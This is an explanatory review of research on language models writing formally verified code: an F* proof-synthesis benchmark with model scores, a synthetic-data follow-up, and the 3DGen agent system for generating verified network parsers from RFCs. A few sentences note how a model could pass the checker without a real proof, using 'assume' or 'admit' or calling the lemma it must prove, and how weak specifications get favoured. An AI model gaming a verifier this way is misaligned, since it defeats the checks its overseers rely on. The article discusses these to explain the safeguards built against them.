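# Shuvendu Lahiri's work on AI-written verified code: proof synthesis in F* and 3DGen

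## Verified code, F* and the claim about AI-generated programs

Formal verification means proving that a program meets its formal specification, with a computer checking every step of the proof. The specification states what the program must do, in a language precise enough for a machine to check. A proof covers every input that the specification admits, whereas testing tries only a handful. Few programmers use formal verification, because writing the proofs has usually taken far more work than writing the program. Language models make verification more valuable because they produce more code than people have time to read, and they may also reduce the work involved by writing the proofs.

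Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research works on both proof synthesis in F* and 3DGen. His background is in formal methods, and Microsoft's product teams have used checkers he helped build to check Windows drivers and Internet Explorer. His colleague Nikhil Swamy leads the work on F*, a programming language made for writing proofs, and co-leads Project Everest, an effort to build and deploy provably secure communication software (Microsoft Research staff pages, *Shuvendu Lahiri* and *Nikhil Swamy*). Saikat Chakraborty, whose field is machine learning for software engineering, is first author of a paper that measures how often models can write F* programs and proofs. Sarah Fakhoury is first author of the paper on 3DGen, a system that turns internet standards documents into verified parsers. Both papers appeared in 2025 at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. The F* paper has seven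 authors, five on the staff of Microsoft Research and two who were interns there.

### Types as specifications

In most programming languages a type describes the shape of a piece of data: this is a whole number, that is a list. In F* a type can pick out almost any set of values that a programmer can define, and so the type of a program can serve as its formal specification. Checking that the program has that type then amounts to verifying it. Chakraborty, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neural Synthesis for SMT-Assisted Proof-Oriented Programming*, introduce the idea with a few small types. The type `int` contains all the integers. Two others narrow it by a condition, with `%` standing for the remainder after division:

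```
nat  = x:int{x >= 0}
even = x:int{x % 2 == 0}
```

Suppose a function takes an `x` of type `even` and returns `x + 2`, and the programmer declares that the result is `even` as well. F* first drops the condition on `x` and treats it as a plain integer, so that the addition makes sense and yields another integer. To count that integer as `even`, F* needs to know that the condition holds for the result, whatever `x` was. It therefore produces this formula:

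```
forall (x:int). x % 2 == 0 ==> (x + 2) % 2 == 0
```

F* sends the formula to Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. Such a solver looks for values that make a formula true, using built-in rules for arithmetic and other theories, and for many formulas it can establish that no such values exist. To prove a statement, one gives the solver its negation. In this example, Z3 checks whether some integer `x` is even while `x + 2` is not. It finds that there is none, so F* accepts the function without the programmer having written a proof.

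F* rejects a false declaration at the same point. *Getting off the ground*, a chapter of F*'s online manual, shows a function that adds one to any integer and is declared to return a `nat`. F* rejects it because adding one to minus five does not give a natural number. Once the programmer restricts the argument to `nat`, F* accepts the same line of code.

Types of this kind scale up to programs that people want. For a function that sorts a list `l` by an ordering `f`, Chakraborty and colleagues give the result `m` this type:

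```
m:list a { sorted f m /\ is_permutation l m }
```

The symbol `/\` means "and". The output must be in order and contain exactly the elements of the input, each the same number of times. Another label in the type requires the function to finish on every input.

Both halves of the condition are necessary, and it is easy to write a weaker condition that looks right. If the output only has to be sorted, a function that always returns the empty list qualifies. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post about verified operating systems, adds requirements one at a time. If the output must also have the right length, a function that returns 0, 1, 2 and so on still qualifies. If every output element must also occur in the input, a function that turns [1,0,1] into [0,0,1] still qualifies. Only a condition on how often each number occurs rules that out.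 A specification is under-constrained if it also accepts behaviour its author meant to exclude, and F* will verify a program against such a specification. The F* manual gives the example of a function meant to return the larger of two integers. If its type specifies only that it takes two integers and returns an integer, a function that always returns 0 is correct.

### Lemmas and the cost of proof

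The sort function also shows where automation gives out. The version in the F* paper is quicksort: take the first element as a pivot, split the rest into smaller and larger elements, sort each part by the same method, and join the results with the pivot in the middle. Any programmer would agree that this neither loses nor duplicates an element. The proof, though, rests on a fact about joining lists:

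```
count x (append l m) = count x l + count x m
```

The equation means that the number of times `x` occurs in the joined list is the sum of its occurrences in the two parts. Because this holds for lists of every length, the proof goes by induction. The equation is obvious when `l` is empty, and if it holds for `l` without its first element, it holds for `l`. Z3 cannot reliably find inductions by itself, so a person has to supply this one, which in F* means writing a short function that calls itself on the rest of the list. F* programmers call such a function a lemma. Its type is the proven fact, and it computes nothing of interest. The quicksort listing has six short lines that do the sorting and six calls to lemmas. The proofs of the lemmas are additional code. Swamy and his colleagues use the term "proof-oriented programming" for writing a program and its machine-checked proof together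 in this way.

Z3 also fails because F* lets programmers state facts about all integers, all lists or all functions, and no algorithm can settle every question of that sort. Z3 therefore searches by rules of thumb. When it can't find a proof, it usually returns "unknown" or runs out of time, and it seldom produces a counterexample. The programmer then gets an error message advising them to spell out the proof in more detail, whether the program is wrong or the proof is just too hard to find.

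*Project Everest*, a June 2026 retrospective by Ahman, Bhargavan, Swamy and colleagues, reports that Z3 settles more than 600,000 separate proof obligations in the project's code. In a build that reuses hints from earlier proofs, the median query takes 17 milliseconds. Fewer than one query in a hundred takes over a second, but these take up half of the solving time and are usually the ones that break. Renaming a variable can make such a proof fail. The work of verification therefore consists largely of getting a small number of hard proofs to succeed and keeping them working as the code around them changes.

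The usual measure of that labour is lines of proof per line of running code. Chakraborty and colleagues cite about 20 for seL4, an operating-system kernel proved correct in the interactive proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They cite 5 for Ironclad, a set of secure applications with their own small operating system, written in the SMT-based language Dafny, and 3 for EverCrypt, a cryptographic library in F*. They hope AI will lower this overhead.

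However, the three figures do not measure how much work automation saves. microkerneldude makes a good argument that the ratio means "very little". The same sort function can need a short or a long proof depending on how much its specification requires, while its code stays the same length. microkerneldude also cites Matichuk and colleagues, who found in 2015 that proof size in interactive proof assistants grows with the square of the statement's size. By the post's count, seL4 has 4,900 lines of specification and Ironclad has 3,500, so part of the difference between 20 and 5 arises because seL4 has more to prove. microkerneldude accepts that solvers reduce the work of proof where they succeed, but doubts that they will soon handle anything as intricate as seL4. The ratios still show that proofs are several times longer than the code, even with a good solver.

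### The claim and its condition

If a model writes safe Rust instead of C, nobody has to worry about memory errors, however weak the model is, because the Rust compiler rejects programs that contain them. Chakraborty and colleagues extend this familiar argument to languages such as F*, whose checkers can reject a program for any departure from its specification. Their central claim is that having AI write code in such a language could remove the need to trust it, "so long as the specification can be audited to match a human's intent".

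The first half of this claim is persuasive. If a model invents a lemma or botches an induction, F* rejects the proof with an error and the model has to try again. A less reliable model needs more attempts to produce a verified program, but a proof that passes the checker is just as trustworthy as one from a better model.

A program can fail to do what a person wants in two ways: the code may not meet its specification, or the specification may not match the person's intent. The code and the specification are both formal objects, so a machine can compare them, and a proof can establish that the code meets the specification for every input. A machine can't compare the specification with the intent in this way, because the intent isn't a formal object. The abstract of one of Lahiri's papers makes the same distinction, describing the first check as a mechanical problem and saying that no algorithm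 can ensure that the specification matches what the user meant. Lahiri calls the work of turning informal wishes into checkable specifications intent formalization, and *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) treats it as the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code.

A better prover does not narrow the gap between specification and intent, and could make it harder to notice. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy than strong ones, as the sorting example shows. If a model writes both the specification and the code, and the process keeps whatever passes the checker, it favours specifications that are too weak. Chakraborty and colleagues note that in earlier Dafny work, where models wrote both, the specifications could be too weak or wrong, and a person had to audit them.

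Auditing the specification is easy for sorting, because a reader who understands "sorted" and "permutation" can judge the one-line type without following the program's recursion. Large systems are harder to audit. By microkerneldude's figures, seL4's specification is more than half as long as its 8,500 lines of code, and Ironclad's is exactly half as long as its 7,000. A reader of the specification can skip the lemmas and low-level detail but still has to read thousands of lines of formal logic, and fewer people can read formal logic than C.

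Some of the choices a specification leaves open are harmless. Merge sort and quicksort have the same type, for example, and most users would be content with either. But the checker cannot distinguish a choice left open deliberately from a requirement omitted by mistake.

### What a proof leaves to trust

Even when the specification is right, F*'s acceptance of a program doesn't guarantee that it is correct, because the checker is itself a large program with bugs of its own. Ahman and colleagues count 26 soundness bugs found in F* over the years, three of them still open when they wrote. Such bugs can lead the checker to accept a false proof. Other proof assistants have had them too, but several, including Lean, Isabelle/HOL and Rocq (formerly Coq), pass every proof through a small core that people can inspect, which F* lacks.

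F* also relies on Z3 and on its own translation of programs into Z3's logic. *Interfacing with an SMT solver*, another chapter of the F* manual, explains that when Z3 reports success, F* accepts the fact as true and never builds a proof that a second tool could check. In practice, Ahman and colleagues have yet to find an F* proof that triggered a soundness bug in Z3. They add that most bugs in F* itself appear only in unusual programs that a typical user rarely writes. This is more reassuring for code written by people than for code from a model that submits one attempt after another until something passes, since that search may well produce such unusual programs. A model could also get past the checker with `assume` or `admit`, two commands that make F* accept a fact without proof while a programmer is still working. A finished proof must contain neither.

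Next, a compiler called KaRaMeL translates the F* program into C, which is usually what runs in products. Ahman and colleagues report six bugs in this step that their paper proof of the translation, KaRaMeL's internal checks and the C compiler had all missed. One concerned 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255. In F*, adding 1 to 255 wraps round to 0, and half of that is 0. C silently widens the numbers before adding, so the same expression gives 128, and the proof about the F* program no longer holds for the C code. Ordinary tests of the finished code exposed all six bugs, which is a fair argument for continuing to test verified software. The C compiler, which the project did not verify, must also be trusted.

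F*, Z3 and KaRaMeL are shared tools, so a repair to one benefits every program that passes through it, and years of use by many people help expose faults. A specification, however, is usually new with each program and may get only one careful reader. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that in their own experiment a person may still have to inspect an answer that F* has accepted, unless the type is so exact that all solutions are equivalent. Their benchmark, FStarDataSet, limits this problem by taking its specifications from code that human experts had already written.

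## The F* benchmark: how often models wrote code that verified

FStarDataSet contains about 600,000 lines of F* from eight open-source projects, including F* itself, with its libraries and examples. Most of the other projects are low-level security software or tools for proving such software correct. For example, HACL* is a cryptographic library with code in Linux, Firefox and Python. EverParse generates parsers for binary data, and some of those parsers run in the Windows kernel. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that earlier tests of AI on languages like F* had used at most a few hundred small problems.

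Each function or lemma in these files yields one problem. The model gets the type and has to write a definition that F* accepts as having that type. For the lemma about joined lists, the type is the equation between the counts, and a correct answer is an induction that proves it. The team dropped duplicates, machine-generated code, definitions of data types and every proof that Z3 finds by itself, which left 32,054 definitions from a November 2023 snapshot. The benchmark is somewhat harder than everyday F* programming because the easiest proofs are gone. An extended version has 54,404 definitions from twelve projects and about 940,000 lines, but the main experiments use the original.

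### Checking one definition at a time

F* normally checks a whole file from top to bottom. To test individual answers, the team wrote a harness, a program that starts F*, loads whatever the definition needs and submits one candidate after another. About a tenth of the original human-written definitions failed when the harness checked them in isolation, because Z3's searches are very sensitive to small changes. The team excluded those definitions from the experiments.

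If the original lemma is still loaded when the harness checks a model's answer, the model can "prove" the lemma by calling it. Even an answer that never mentions the lemma may pass, because Z3 can use it automatically. Mistakes like this are hard to notice because they only let wrong answers through. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore changed F* so that it can load a compiled file only up to the definition being tested. The model's answer can then use exactly what the human author had available. The harness also rejects answers that use `assume` or `admit`.

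### Two test sets and three classes

The team split the data into training and test sets by file rather than by definition. Every file that a training file depends on is also in the training set, so nothing in the training set builds on the test problems. The intra-project test uses other files from the same six projects. The cross-project test uses only problems from miTLS and EverQuic-Crypto, two projects that the models never trained on. Both implement protocols for encrypted internet traffic.

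The benchmark also sorts definitions by how much their types pin down:

| Class | Training | Intra-project test | Cross-project test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply typed | 6,736 | 1,248 | 149 |
| Dependently typed | 12,047 | 3,111 | 1,431 |
| Proofs | 3,996 | 1,606 | 189 |
| All | 22,779 | 5,965 | 1,769 |

Simply typed definitions have types that most languages could express, or nearly express. For example, if the type is a function from `nat` to `nat`, a function that always returns 42 would count as correct. The type of a proof is a proposition, like the equation about joined lists, and F*'s logic treats all proofs of a proposition as equivalent. Dependently typed definitions are everything between those two classes. Their types can refer to particular values, as the sort function's type refers to the input list, and they range from loose to very exact.

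### From a type to ten answers

For each problem, the system first searches the training set for examples whose types are similar to the problem's type. It compares types using an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. It then adds the closest matches and their definitions to the prompt.

Next the system guesses which existing functions and lemmas the answer will need. Chakraborty and colleagues call these premises, and they trained a small embedding model `e` to rank them. For a training definition `g`, they took the premises `p` that the human answer used and an equal number `n` of random others, `q`, that were available but unused. Training then made this quantity as small as possible:

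```
1/(2n) × sum over i of [ (e(g)·e(q_i))² + (e(g)·e(p_i) − 1)² ]
```

The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The formula's value is smallest when that sum is 1 for every premise the answer used and 0 for every other premise. For a new problem, the premises that score closest to the goal go into the prompt. The prompt gives only their names, because including their types left room for fewer premises and lowered the scores.

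The prompt combined the type, the related examples, the premises and the file context (the definitions earlier in the same file). The team allowed 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the context, 400 for the examples, 300 for the premises and 500 for the answer, within an overall limit of 2,048.

The researchers then fine-tuned three fairly small open models, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), Orca-2 (7 billion) and StarCoder (15.5 billion), training them further for this task on prompts paired with the human definitions. OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got the same prompts without fine-tuning. Each model generated ten answers to each problem, with some randomness so that they differed, and the harness checked them all. The score, verify@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers passes. The models could not repair failed answers because they were not given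 F*'s error messages, which human F* programmers routinely work from.

### The scores

The table gives the percentage of problems solved by models from 2023. These results are now out of date. According to *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a newer chapter of F*'s online manual, agents have since written single F* projects of over 100,000 lines.

| Model | Intra-project, verify@1 | Intra-project, verify@10 | Cross-project, verify@1 | Cross-project, verify@10 |
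|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.51 | 29.81 | 6.67 | 18.54 |
| GPT-4 | 19.41 | 36.38 | 13.00 | 28.49 |
| StarCoder, not fine-tuned | 1.89 | 12.27 | 0.73 | 6.90 |
| Phi-2, fine-tuned | 17.28 | 31.10 | 8.59 | 20.97 |
| Orca-2, fine-tuned | 14.90 | 30.61 | 7.74 | 18.37 |
| StarCoder, fine-tuned | 27.95 | 43.98 | 16.73 | 32.90 |

Fine-tuned StarCoder did best throughout. On the cross-project test, it solved about 582 of the 1,769 problems (33%) with ten answers each, roughly twice as many as with one. Pooling the answers of every model, fine-tuned or not, raised this to 45.56% but required 80 answers per problem.

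The cross-project results suggest that fine-tuning taught the small models a good deal of F*, and not only the habits of the six projects they were trained on. Before fine-tuning, none of the small models could solve 451 cross-project problems that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 could. After fine-tuning, at least one small model solved 314 of these, and the small models also solved 165 problems that neither GPT model could. All the models still did better on the intra-project test. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this partly to retrieval, because the related examples came only from the training set, which contained nothing from the two unseen projects.

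Two successes illustrate what StarCoder could do. In one, it had to write a function that filters an ordered set, with a type that specifies in detail what the result must contain. StarCoder wrote an ordinary recursive function, and F* proved that it matched the type. The other is a lemma from EverQuic-Crypto about the first byte of a message header, which StarCoder proved by adapting a similar proof from earlier in the file. Verified code contains many such near-repetitions, which are tedious for people to write, so a model that can only adapt proofs is still useful.

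### What went wrong, and what the prompt contributed

Without fine-tuning, small models mostly produced code that F* could not parse. After fine-tuning, their most common error was using a name that F* could not find, as it was for GPT-4. One of StarCoder's failed proofs looks plausible except for a call to a lemma, `lemma_eq_intro`, that isn't available at that point. The remaining failed answers had valid syntax and real names, but either a value had the wrong type or Z3 could not complete the proof.

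To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, the team fine-tuned Phi-2 several more times, leaving out one part each time. With the full prompt, the model solved 31.10% of the intra-project problems and 20.97% of the cross-project ones. Without the file context, those scores fell to 21.89% and 10.97%. This is unsurprising, since the earlier part of a file often defines the terms that appear in the type. Leaving out the related examples lowered the intra-project score by about five points but did not lower the cross-project score.

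Leaving out the premises made almost no difference. That could mean that premises don't help or that the system had picked the wrong ones, so the team also tried ideal premises, the exact names used in the human answer. The score rose to 35.84%, and errors from unknown names fell from 30,108 to 22,149. Better selection would therefore help, but even with the right names in the prompt, Phi-2 failed on nearly two thirds of the problems.

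### Did the small models really win?

The abstract's main finding is that small fine-tuned models "compare favorably" with large ones while using much less computation. This was true under the limit of 2,048 tokens, but that limit lowered GPT-4's score. Chakraborty and colleagues tested the limit's effect on 100 randomly chosen problems. With the short prompts, GPT-4 solved 37 and StarCoder 45, close to their scores on the whole intra-project test. With room for 16,000 tokens, most of it for file context, GPT-4 solved 50.

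A gap of five problems in a hundred could easily be chance, so the sample does not establish that GPT-4 was better, but there are no longer grounds for saying that StarCoder was. GPT-4's gain from 37 to 50 on the same problems is harder to dismiss as chance, and it fits the Phi-2 result on file context. Cost still favors the fine-tuned models, which can run on modest hardware, whereas the team found GPT-4 with long prompts too expensive to run on the full benchmark.

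### A third to a half of what?

Chakraborty and colleagues also conclude that models can automate "somewhere between a third and a half of proofs". The figure matches StarCoder's 32.90% and 43.98%, but those percentages cover all definitions. Only 27% of the intra-project problems and 11% of the cross-project ones belong to the proof class, and every model did worst on that class. Many dependently typed functions, such as the sort function, do contain proof steps, but "a third to a half of definitions" would have been more accurate.

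Reading the figure as a share of the labour would be a bigger mistake, because every problem comes with a type that an expert has written, in a file that usually already contains the necessary lemmas. Someone had to think of the lemma about joined lists, state it correctly and put it in the right place. By the paper's own account, its methods could not break a proof into suitable lemmas and specifications.

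StarCoder scored higher on the extended dataset. With its original fine-tuning, it reached 56.07% on the new intra-project test and 58.13% on the new cross-project one. The team had improved retrieval so that related examples could come from any file that does not depend on the one in question, including files in the same unseen project. This probably helped, but the problems had also changed. The average cross-project definition shrank from 7.45 lines to 3.93, and the share of simply typed definitions grew from 8% to 44%, although the share of proofs also rose, from 11% to 19%. These runs don't show how much of the 25-point rise is due to retrieval. GPT-4 has no score on the extended set because a full run would have taken too many resources.

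### Leaks, clones and loose types

All eight projects are public on GitHub, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had very likely seen some of the answers during their original training, as Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge. This makes the GPT scores a less reliable measure of skill on new code, but it can't explain StarCoder's lead with short prompts, since seeing the answers would have helped the GPT models.

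A smaller problem is that the fine-tuned models' training set contains some of the test definitions under other names. The team found 343 of these in the intra-project test and 7 in the cross-project test. They argue that the surrounding code differs and that real developers also reuse code. A stronger defence is that removing all 343 would lower StarCoder's intra-project score only from 44% to about 41%, even if it had solved every one by copying.

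Loose types are the more serious limit, because they can occur in any problem outside the proof class, which means up to 89% of the cross-project problems. The models did worst on proofs, the only class in which F*'s acceptance is enough to show that an answer is correct. Accepted answers from fine-tuned models were closer to the original human-written text than those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which offers some indirect reassurance. But similar text can behave differently, and the paper does not report how many accepted answers a person would have rejected.

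### Training on synthetic proofs

Training on more F* was an obvious way to raise the scores, but very little F* code exists. The Stack v2, a standard collection of over three billion source files, contains fewer than 30,000 F* files. In *Building A Proof-Oriented Programmer That Is 64% Better Than GPT-4o*, Zhang, Wang and Sun (2025) had language models write more. They showed the models the context of a real F* file and a few examples, and asked for a new type and a definition that satisfies it. F* checked the results. Correct definitions became training data, and failures became repair exercises, each with a wrong answer, its error message and a corrected version. The method worked better for short, simple definitions than for long ones.

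The final training mixture had 30,000 real definitions, 30,000 synthetic ones, 60,000 repair exercises and 180,000 short coding tasks in F* and other languages. Zhang and colleagues used it to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and named the result PoPilot. They tested it on 1,000 randomly chosen problems from existing F* projects that they had kept out of the training data. Each model wrote five answers to each problem. If all five failed, the model was given one of them with F*'s error message and tried five times to repair it.

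PoPilot solved 39.4% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 23.9%, a difference of 15.5 percentage points. The 64% in the title is the relative improvement. GPT-4o was also a weak baseline. When models had ten fresh attempts at each problem and no repair, DeepSeek-Coder-33B was the best model without F* fine-tuning. It solved 28.8%, compared with 23.8% for GPT-4o and 38.5% for PoPilot. Prompts were limited to 4,096 tokens, so the doubt about StarCoder's lead over GPT-4 also applies to these results.

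Zhang and colleagues show that synthetic data helps, but most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on real definitions, the kind of training that Chakraborty and colleagues had already tried. On the same ten-answer measure, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 26.9%. Fine-tuning on the real definitions alone raised the score to 35.3%, and everything else in the mixture added 3.2 points.

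Their experiment also tested returning error messages to the model, which the earlier work had not done, and the benefit was small. With PoPilot, five answers and five repairs beat ten fresh answers by less than a percentage point, and with GPT-4o the two methods did equally well. When Zhang and colleagues damaged correct proofs at random and trained a model to restore them, it became no better at repair. Training on errors that models had made roughly doubled successful repairs, from 2.2% of the problems to 4.2%. PoPilot was also better than GPT-4o at fixing GPT-4o's failed proofs.

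## 3DGen: from internet standards to verified parsers

The F* benchmark supplied the specifications, but with 3DGen, models write those too, starting from an RFC. An RFC is a document that defines an internet standard, mostly in English prose. The resulting programs are parsers, which read incoming bytes, check that they form a valid message and interpret each part.

Attackers target parsers because parsers handle untrusted data before any other code has checked it. Network messages often contain a field that gives the length of the data after it. If a C program uses that length without comparing it with the size of the message, it may read or overwrite memory that holds other data. Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues (2022) give an example from Linux in *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*. In 2019, developers added a missing bounds check to the kernel's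 code for reading the headers of TCP, the protocol that delivers data across the internet complete and in order. The file containing that code had been in the kernel for about 20 years.

### What EverParse guarantees

EverParse generates C parsers from message formats described in 3D, a small language modelled on C's type definitions. It translates each description into F* and checks it, and KaRaMeL then produces the C code. Swamy and colleagues proved the general method correct once, so users get a verified parser without writing any proofs.

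The language's manual, Project Everest's *3d*, lists the guarantees. The parser never accesses memory out of bounds, and its arithmetic never overflows. It accepts every message that fits the description and rejects all others. It also reads each input byte at most once, which matters when an attacker can change the message while the program is working on it. Suppose a program reads a length of 10, finds it acceptable, and reads the length again before copying the data. An attacker who changes the 10 to 10,000 between the two readings gets past the check. Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running virtual machines, must guard against this because a malicious guest machine may be able to alter a message as Hyper-V reads it. EverParse code now checks every network packet that passes through Hyper-V, according to *EverParse* (2025), Ramananandro's talk to the IETF, which develops most internet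 standards.

Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *3DGen*, illustrate the language with the optional fields of a TCP header. Slightly shortened, part of their example looks like this:

```
typedef struct _MAX_SEG_SIZE {
  UINT8    Length;
  UINT16BE MaxSegSize;
} MAX_SEG_SIZE;

typedef struct _OPTION {
  UINT8 Kind { Kind == 0 || Kind == 1 || Kind == 2 };
  OPTION_OF_KIND(Kind) payload;
} OPTION;
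```

An option starts with one byte, `Kind`, and the condition in braces limits it to three values. Nothing follows kinds 0 and 1, while kind 2 has a `MAX_SEG_SIZE` payload. The letters `BE` mean that the more significant byte comes first, as is usual in network protocols. If the writer forgets them, the parser reads 1,460 as 46,085, and EverParse will still verify the C code. The example also leaves `Length` unconstrained, although the RFC fixes it at 4.

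Most of the effort goes into working out a format's actual rules. Fakhoury and colleagues report that engineers took 18 months to develop about 5,000 lines of 3D for a set of Microsoft networking protocols. Ramananandro estimates in *From Legacy to Verified Parsers with AI* (2025) that the Hyper-V work took roughly one person-year and 6,000 lines. The engineers had to read documents and old code, write tests, and avoid breaking software that relied on the old parsers.

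### The agents and their tests

3DGen divides the job among three GPT-4 agents that share a chat. The domain expert has the RFC and explains the format. The 3D developer has the 2,000-line language manual and writes the draft. The planner runs the tools and reports the results. If a draft doesn't compile, the planner posts the error message to the chat. If it does, EverParse turns it into a parser, and the planner runs the parser on a set of test packets and reports any that the parser misclassifies. The team allowed 15 rounds of corrections per attempt and made five attempts at each format. Some RFCs were too long for GPT-4, so the researchers picked out the pages on the header format by hand.

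One failure involved VXLAN, a protocol for building virtual networks. The RFC's prose mentions a flag called I and then seven reserved bits. Only the diagram shows that four of the reserved bits come before the flag and three after it. The agents put the fields in the wrong order and corrected the draft after a test packet failed.

To build the tests, the team collected a few real packets for each format. They ran the loop once with these to get a single draft, then used a new tool, 3DTestGen, to generate 200 more packets from that draft. 3DTestGen translates a draft into a logical formula and uses Z3 to find a sequence of bytes that the draft accepts, or one that it rejects. It also generates packets to exercise each of the draft's branches, such as a condition holding or failing.

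3DGen used Wireshark, a program that engineers use to inspect network traffic, to label each generated packet as valid or invalid. This took some work because Wireshark normally reads a header as part of a complete packet and reports errors when contents are missing or checksums are wrong.

### A packet that separates two drafts

3DTestGen can also compare two drafts. Take a message of two bytes, `first` and `second`, and suppose that draft A requires `first > 42` while draft B requires `first >= 42`. Packets that begin with 7 or 200 won't reveal the difference, since both drafts reject the former and accept the latter. 3DTestGen therefore asks Z3 two questions, each about inputs of at least two bytes:

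```
B accepts, A rejects:   first >= 42  and  not (first > 42)
A accepts, B rejects:   first > 42   and  not (first >= 42)
```

The solutions to the first question are the packets with `first = 42` and any value for `second`, so Z3 might return the packet 42, 0. The second question has no solution, which proves that B accepts everything A accepts. If neither question had a solution, the drafts would be equivalent for packets of every length.

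Z3 can't determine which draft is right. Somebody has to find out whether a message starting with 42 is valid, and prose is a poor guide to such boundaries. Fakhoury and colleagues use the example `first > 42`, which excludes 42, but they write in their appendix that the parser fails when the first byte is less than 42, which would let 42 through.

### Results on 20 formats

Judged by Wireshark's labels, 3DGen produced a passing specification for nine of the 20 formats. It made five attempts at each format, and 23 of the 100 attempts succeeded. UDP, a simple alternative to TCP, and IGMP, which manages group broadcasts, passed all five times. The other seven successful formats, including IPv4, the older version of the internet's addressing protocol, passed one to three times each.

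Fakhoury and colleagues attribute the 11 failures to Wireshark accepting packets that break the rules in the RFC. For example, the RFC for RTP, which carries audio and video, defines version 2 of the protocol. 3DGen's drafts required a 2 in the version field, but Wireshark accepted other numbers. Wireshark also accepted non-zero version numbers in GRE, a protocol for wrapping one packet in another, probably because a variant of GRE uses version 1 and Wireshark handles both with the same code. For IPv6, they report that Wireshark instead rejected packets that the drafts accepted, because it also checks the packet carried inside.

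Two authors then checked the tests for these 11 formats against the RFCs and corrected labels by hand. When no existing draft passed with the corrected labels, they reran the loop. Every format ended up with at least one passing specification.

Lahiri's 2026 article on intent formalization names DNS, TLS extensions and QUIC as examples of the 20 formats, but none of them is on the 3DGen paper's list. The parsers for TLS and QUIC came from QuackyDucky, another front end to EverParse, according to Project Everest's *Verified efficient parsing for binary data formats*, so he may have confused the two projects.

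### How good were the labels?

Correcting the labels was reasonable, since Wireshark is a diagnostic tool and tolerates odd packets by design. But some of the rules that the authors took from the RFCs are doubtful. One requires the reserved bits in VXLAN to be zero. The VXLAN standard, RFC 7348, requires senders to set them to zero and receivers to ignore them, so a receiver that follows it would accept the packets that Wireshark accepted. Another rule forbids a zero in TCP's window field. A receiver whose buffer is full sends a zero window to make the other side wait, so a parser that enforced the rule would discard legitimate packets.

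For VXLAN, strictness may be a deliberate choice. Ramananandro advised the IETF audience to "be paranoid about what you receive", and a parser that rejects unexpected bits gives attackers fewer opportunities. But it can also break when a later version of the protocol gives those bits a meaning. The text of the RFC does not settle how to weigh these risks, so someone has to decide.

The tests also missed some errors. For eight formats, 3DGen produced more than one passing specification, and in seven of those cases 3DTestGen found that they were not all equivalent. One draft for ARP, which matches internet addresses to hardware addresses, allowed arbitrary extra data at the end of the message. It passed because no test packet had invalid data there. Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that a user could always choose the stricter draft. That would have worked for ARP, but it would also favour drafts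 with mistakes like the ban on zero windows.

### Against the experts' own specifications

For seven formats there was a better check, because EverParse's authors had already published handwritten specifications as samples. 3DTestGen compared them with 3DGen's versions:

| Format | Result |
|---|---|
| IPv6 | Equivalent |
| Ethernet | Equivalent |
| UDP | Handwritten version lacked a constraint on the length field |
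| ICMP | Handwritten version made an unused field too short |
| VXLAN | Handwritten version made the network identifier too short |
| TCP | 3DGen's version lacked constraints on the options |
| IPv4 | 3DGen's version lacked constraints on the header length, total length and options |

The three errors in the handwritten specifications are the best evidence for 3DGen. EverParse's own developers had made them, and EverParse would have generated verified parsers with the same errors. After the team corrected them, Z3 proved the handwritten and generated specifications equivalent, and EverParse's maintainers merged the fixes.

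The two under-constrained specifications are for TCP and IPv4. For TCP, the handwritten version has 17 constraints and 3DGen's has three. Among other things, 3DGen's version never checks the SYN flag, which marks the opening of a connection and determines whether the maximum segment size option is allowed. The IPv4 specification is more worrying because it had passed on Wireshark's original labels. Of the nine formats that passed on those labels, only UDP and IPv4 had handwritten specifications to compare with. The comparison found a fault in one of these two, and nobody compared the other seven.

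The way the team generated the tests helps explain the omissions. 3DTestGen looks for packets that satisfy or violate the conditions in a draft. If the first draft leaves out a rule about the header length, 3DTestGen has no condition to test and will only by chance generate a packet that breaks the rule. Later drafts that also omit the rule then pass the tests. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the draft limits the completeness of the tests.

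The researchers repaired the IPv4 specification by generating new tests from the handwritten one. 3DGen then produced two specifications, both equivalent to the handwritten one, so the agents could express the missing rules once tests checked for them. But generating those tests required a correct specification, which someone working on a new format would not have.

### What "provably correct" covers

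The paper's title describes the parsers as "provably correct." The proof covers the step from 3D to C, as long as the tools behind it are sound. The step from the RFC to 3D has no proof, only tests and human reading.

The first step is still valuable because even a parser generated from a poor specification can't overrun memory the way the Linux code could. But the guarantee covers only the parser, not the rest of the program. If the specification doesn't constrain the header length in an IPv4 packet, the parser accepts a false length, and C code that later relies on it may make the kind of memory error EverParse was meant to prevent.

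People also have much less to read in 3D than in C. 3DGen's specifications average 26 lines. The longest is 99 lines and describes ICMP, which carries error and diagnostic messages. EverParse turns that specification into 1,208 lines of C. A careful reader can compare 99 lines with the RFC, but a missing constraint is harder to notice than a wrong one. Ramananandro also warns of a "loss of trust" because people no longer write the specification themselves. An engineer who spends months working out a format learns things about it that a reviewer of a finished draft may not.

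Fakhoury and colleagues caution against using 3DGen to copy an older tool's behaviour blindly. They want people to use it to refine a specification step by step while building a curated set of tests. This is a fair reply to the complaint about relabelling, since people consulted the RFC when a draft disagreed with Wireshark, and the tests improved. On this view, however, 3DGen shares credit for the success on all 20 formats with two of its authors, who know 3D well. The result does not show how a newcomer would do, or how much of the original 18 months the tool would save. The 20 generated specifications total only about 500 lines.

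The 3DGen paper describes plans for user studies of whether such tools make it easier for people to write correct programs in unfamiliar languages. Ramananandro's list of publications on *EverParse* includes no user study of 3DGen, and Lahiri's 2026 article reports none.

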